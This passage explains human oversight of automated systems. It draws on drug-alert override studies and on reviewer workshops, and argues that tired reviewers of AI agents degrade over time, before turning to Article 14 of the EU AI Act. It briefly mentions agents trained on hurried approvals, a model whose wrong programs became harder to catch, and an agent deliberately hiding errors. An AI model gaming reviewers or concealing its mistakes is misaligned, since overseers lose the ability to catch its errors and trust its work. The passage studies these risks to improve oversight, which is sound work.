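Routine records do not have this gap, because a computer can log every decision, not just the dramatic ones. Some of the longest-running records concern drug alerts. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that can be dangerous together, the hospital's software shows a warning, and the doctor either changes the prescription or overrides the alert. The software typically uses a list of known interactions rather than a trained model, but the doctor is in a similar position to someone using an AI agent that keeps asking for permission. In both cases, a message interrupts the work and one click dismisses it.

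Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the last six months of Brigham and Women's Hospital's own software in Boston with the first six months of the commercial system that replaced it in 2015. They counted an alert as accepted if the doctor cancelled the new drug or stopped the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
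| Interrupting alerts per 100 drug orders | about 2 | about 11 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Medium-severity alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| All interrupting alerts accepted | 30.7% | 6.2% |

The figure was 100% under the old system because the software did not allow doctors to order the most dangerous combinations. The new system let them override every alert, so the fall to 8.4% does not by itself show that they paid much less attention.

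The overall acceptance rate is also misleading. It fell from 30.7% with the old system to 6.2% with the new one, but alerts rose from 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Doctors therefore accepted roughly as many alerts as before, about 0.6 per 100 orders with the old system and 0.7 with the new one. If all the additional alerts had been trivial, the acceptance rate would have fallen in the same way even if doctors had paid as much attention as before.

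Wright and colleagues compared alerts for the same pairs of drugs in both systems. Acceptance of alerts about the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin fell from 31.7% in the old system to 17.9% in the new one. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. The old system had also shown both alerts and let doctors override them, so neither a longer list of interactions nor forced acceptance explains these declines.

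*Alert fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as their number grows, is one possible explanation. The hospital tested it in March 2016 by hiding the least severe interaction alerts, which halved the number that interrupted doctors. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for those of medium severity. Both increases were statistically significant, but the second reversed only about a tenth of the drop in acceptance since the old system. The test may understate the effect of fatigue, because doctors still saw many other warnings, such as those about allergies and doses. Alerts of all kinds fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors who had stopped trusting the alerts may also have needed longer to start reading them again.

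Wright and colleagues think changes in the display and procedure mattered more. In the old system, an alert appeared as soon as the doctor chose a drug, and the doctor had to deal with each one separately. In the new system, alerts appeared together when the doctor was about to sign the order, and a single click could override them all. Severe alerts differed from mild ones only in their colour, icon and label. Years earlier, acceptance of medium-severity alerts had risen from 10% to 29% when the hospital's old software began treating severity levels differently. The new system reversed that change, and acceptance fell again. But several features changed at once, so it is unclear from the study how much each contributed.

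If doctors can't override an alert, they have to accept it, but they may then be unable to give a drug that a patient needs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a research review, mentions an alert that was nearly impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

High override rates are common. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). A doctor who does either has read the alert and followed its advice, although the record counts it as overridden. But the reason records only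 an intention, and some doctors may pick whichever one dismisses the alert fastest.

Someone has to review overrides to tell sensible ones from careless ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports on a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts. Pharmacists reviewed overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Many alerts were false alarms because the software did not use facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* cites a 2017 analysis in which doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts, 68%, but 38% of the overrides were inappropriate.

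These figures set an upper limit on the share of justified alerts that doctors acted on. Even if every alert they accepted was justified, the share can't have been higher than

accepted alerts / (accepted alerts + wrongly overridden alerts).

| | Teaching hospital | 2017 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 88.2% | 68% |
| Overrides judged wrong | 3.2% | 38% |
| Alerts wrongly overridden, as a share of all alerts | 2.8% | 25.8% |
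| Justified alerts acted on, at most | 81% | 55% |

The doctors who overrode more alerts may therefore have been better at recognising the ones that mattered. The comparison is rough because the standards for judging an override wrong probably differed and the reviewed overrides may not have been typical. It still shows that an override rate is weak evidence of doctors' judgment unless someone checks the decisions behind it.

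The same applies to people who approve an AI agent's requests. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user reads every request and refuses exactly those ten, while a careless user who refuses ten at random has only about a one-in-ten chance of stopping any of the harmful ones. Both approve 99% of requests. If a developer publishes that rate, it shows only that users rarely refuse, which could be because they are inattentive or because the agent seldom asks for anything harmful.

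Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest more informative measures. An organisation could check whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers spend longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. It could also check whether they disagree less often as a long session goes on. These signs are less direct evidence than planted errors, and none is conclusive. An experienced reviewer may be fast because they know where to look, and an agent may need fewer corrections because it has improved.

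Such measurements can also backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff instead of supporting them. People also adapt to what an organisation measures. For example, a reviewer required to spend at least 60 seconds on each request can leave it open on the screen while doing something else.

### What reviewers say they need

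Records of clicks don't show how people understand their task. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises, with 41 answers each. They worked on paper, with a sample solution and the AI's points beside the answers.

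Participants had less than 15 seconds per answer, yet most began by grading everything themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which nobody had asked them to do. They soon found that they didn't have time for this and that it defeated the purpose of having an AI. One knew that the job was to oversee the system, but the pages looked like exams, and the participant graded them that way, explaining that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits".

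Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: a clear idea of one's role and responsibilities, an understanding of what the AI was good and bad at, a sense of contributing something meaningful, and contact with other people or with the AI itself. Participants then designed their own displays on paper. Two groups replaced the usual choice to accept or reject each answer with a single button to finish the whole task. This design would discourage people from grading every answer, but its records would not show which answers anyone had looked at. Other designs sorted the answers so that reviewers could begin with those the AI was least confident about, which helps only where low confidence is a good sign of error.

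A reviewer's idea of the job also affects which errors they look for. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, where the only possible error is a mark that is too high. This seemed efficient, but every correction took points away from a student, and the participant felt bad about that. Another looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, which mainly uncovers marks that are too low, and found the work more satisfying. An organisation that leaves the role vague may therefore get very different reviews of the same outputs.

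Some of the participants' wishes could make review worse. Two groups wanted the AI to have a friendly character, such as a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues note that a humanlike AI may increase bias. The workshops are good evidence of what can make oversight confusing or tedious. They did not measure how many grading errors people caught or test the new designs, so they don't show whether meeting the participants' needs would help anyone catch more errors.

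### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an *irony of automation* in 1983. The more a machine can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is going on. Yet the operator has to take over in the rare and difficult situations that the machine cannot handle.

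Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse, and they sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to check the agent's plan, its actions and their possible consequences while also trying to get their own work done. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it and keeps asking for approval. Tired users then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. As they hand over more of the work, they also lose the skills they would need to find the agent's mistakes, and beginners may never acquire them.

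They add that training could turn this decline into a feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version of the agent on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever is short, confident and easy to skim, training rewards agents for producing such outputs, which give reviewers even less reason to look closely. Wen and colleagues demonstrated part of this loop when they rewarded a model for passing a few easy tests and its wrong programs became harder to catch. However, their reviewers had little time, and the researchers did not measure whether reviewers became worse at reviewing as the model changed.

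The evidence for the loss of skill is less direct. Much of it comes from people who used AI to do tasks such as writing essays, not from people who spent months reviewing AI outputs. A reviewer who regularly has to find errors may keep skills that an essay writer would lose. Drug alerts offer a long record of repeated review. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, the share of allergy alerts that doctors overrode at two large medical centres rose only slightly, from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. At the Boston hospital, acceptance fell far more when the software changed. Override rates do not measure skill, so these records neither confirm nor refute the argument.

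Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired person may not read them, and that no display can correct a workload that leaves too little time for review. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that today's rules require oversight, and that systems trained on the preferences of worn-out reviewers would learn the wrong things.

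Another objection is that a better agent can be safer overall even if its reviewers become less attentive, because it makes fewer errors for them to miss. This is not very reassuring if the remaining errors are the most harmful ones, or if an agent is deliberately hiding them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and organisations, drawn from earlier research, but did not test them together. Developers would have agents ask for approval less often but at more important moments, group related actions together, and have users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Organisations would provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from a quick yes. Some of these measures, such as breaks and rotation, do not depend on reviewers noticing their own tiredness.

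### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law makes developers responsible for oversight too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. Developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must let overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its outputs, interpret those outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system.

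Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they can realistically do it for every decision. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch. A company could provide an override button, a warning about overreliance and a manual, and still not know how many wrong outputs its reviewers accept. A lamp like the one at Three Mile Island should fail the requirement that people can interpret outputs correctly, but no one would discover the failure without testing the lamp with a stuck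 valve.

Article 14 adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if both see the same misleading picture, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the record will show that both approved the match.
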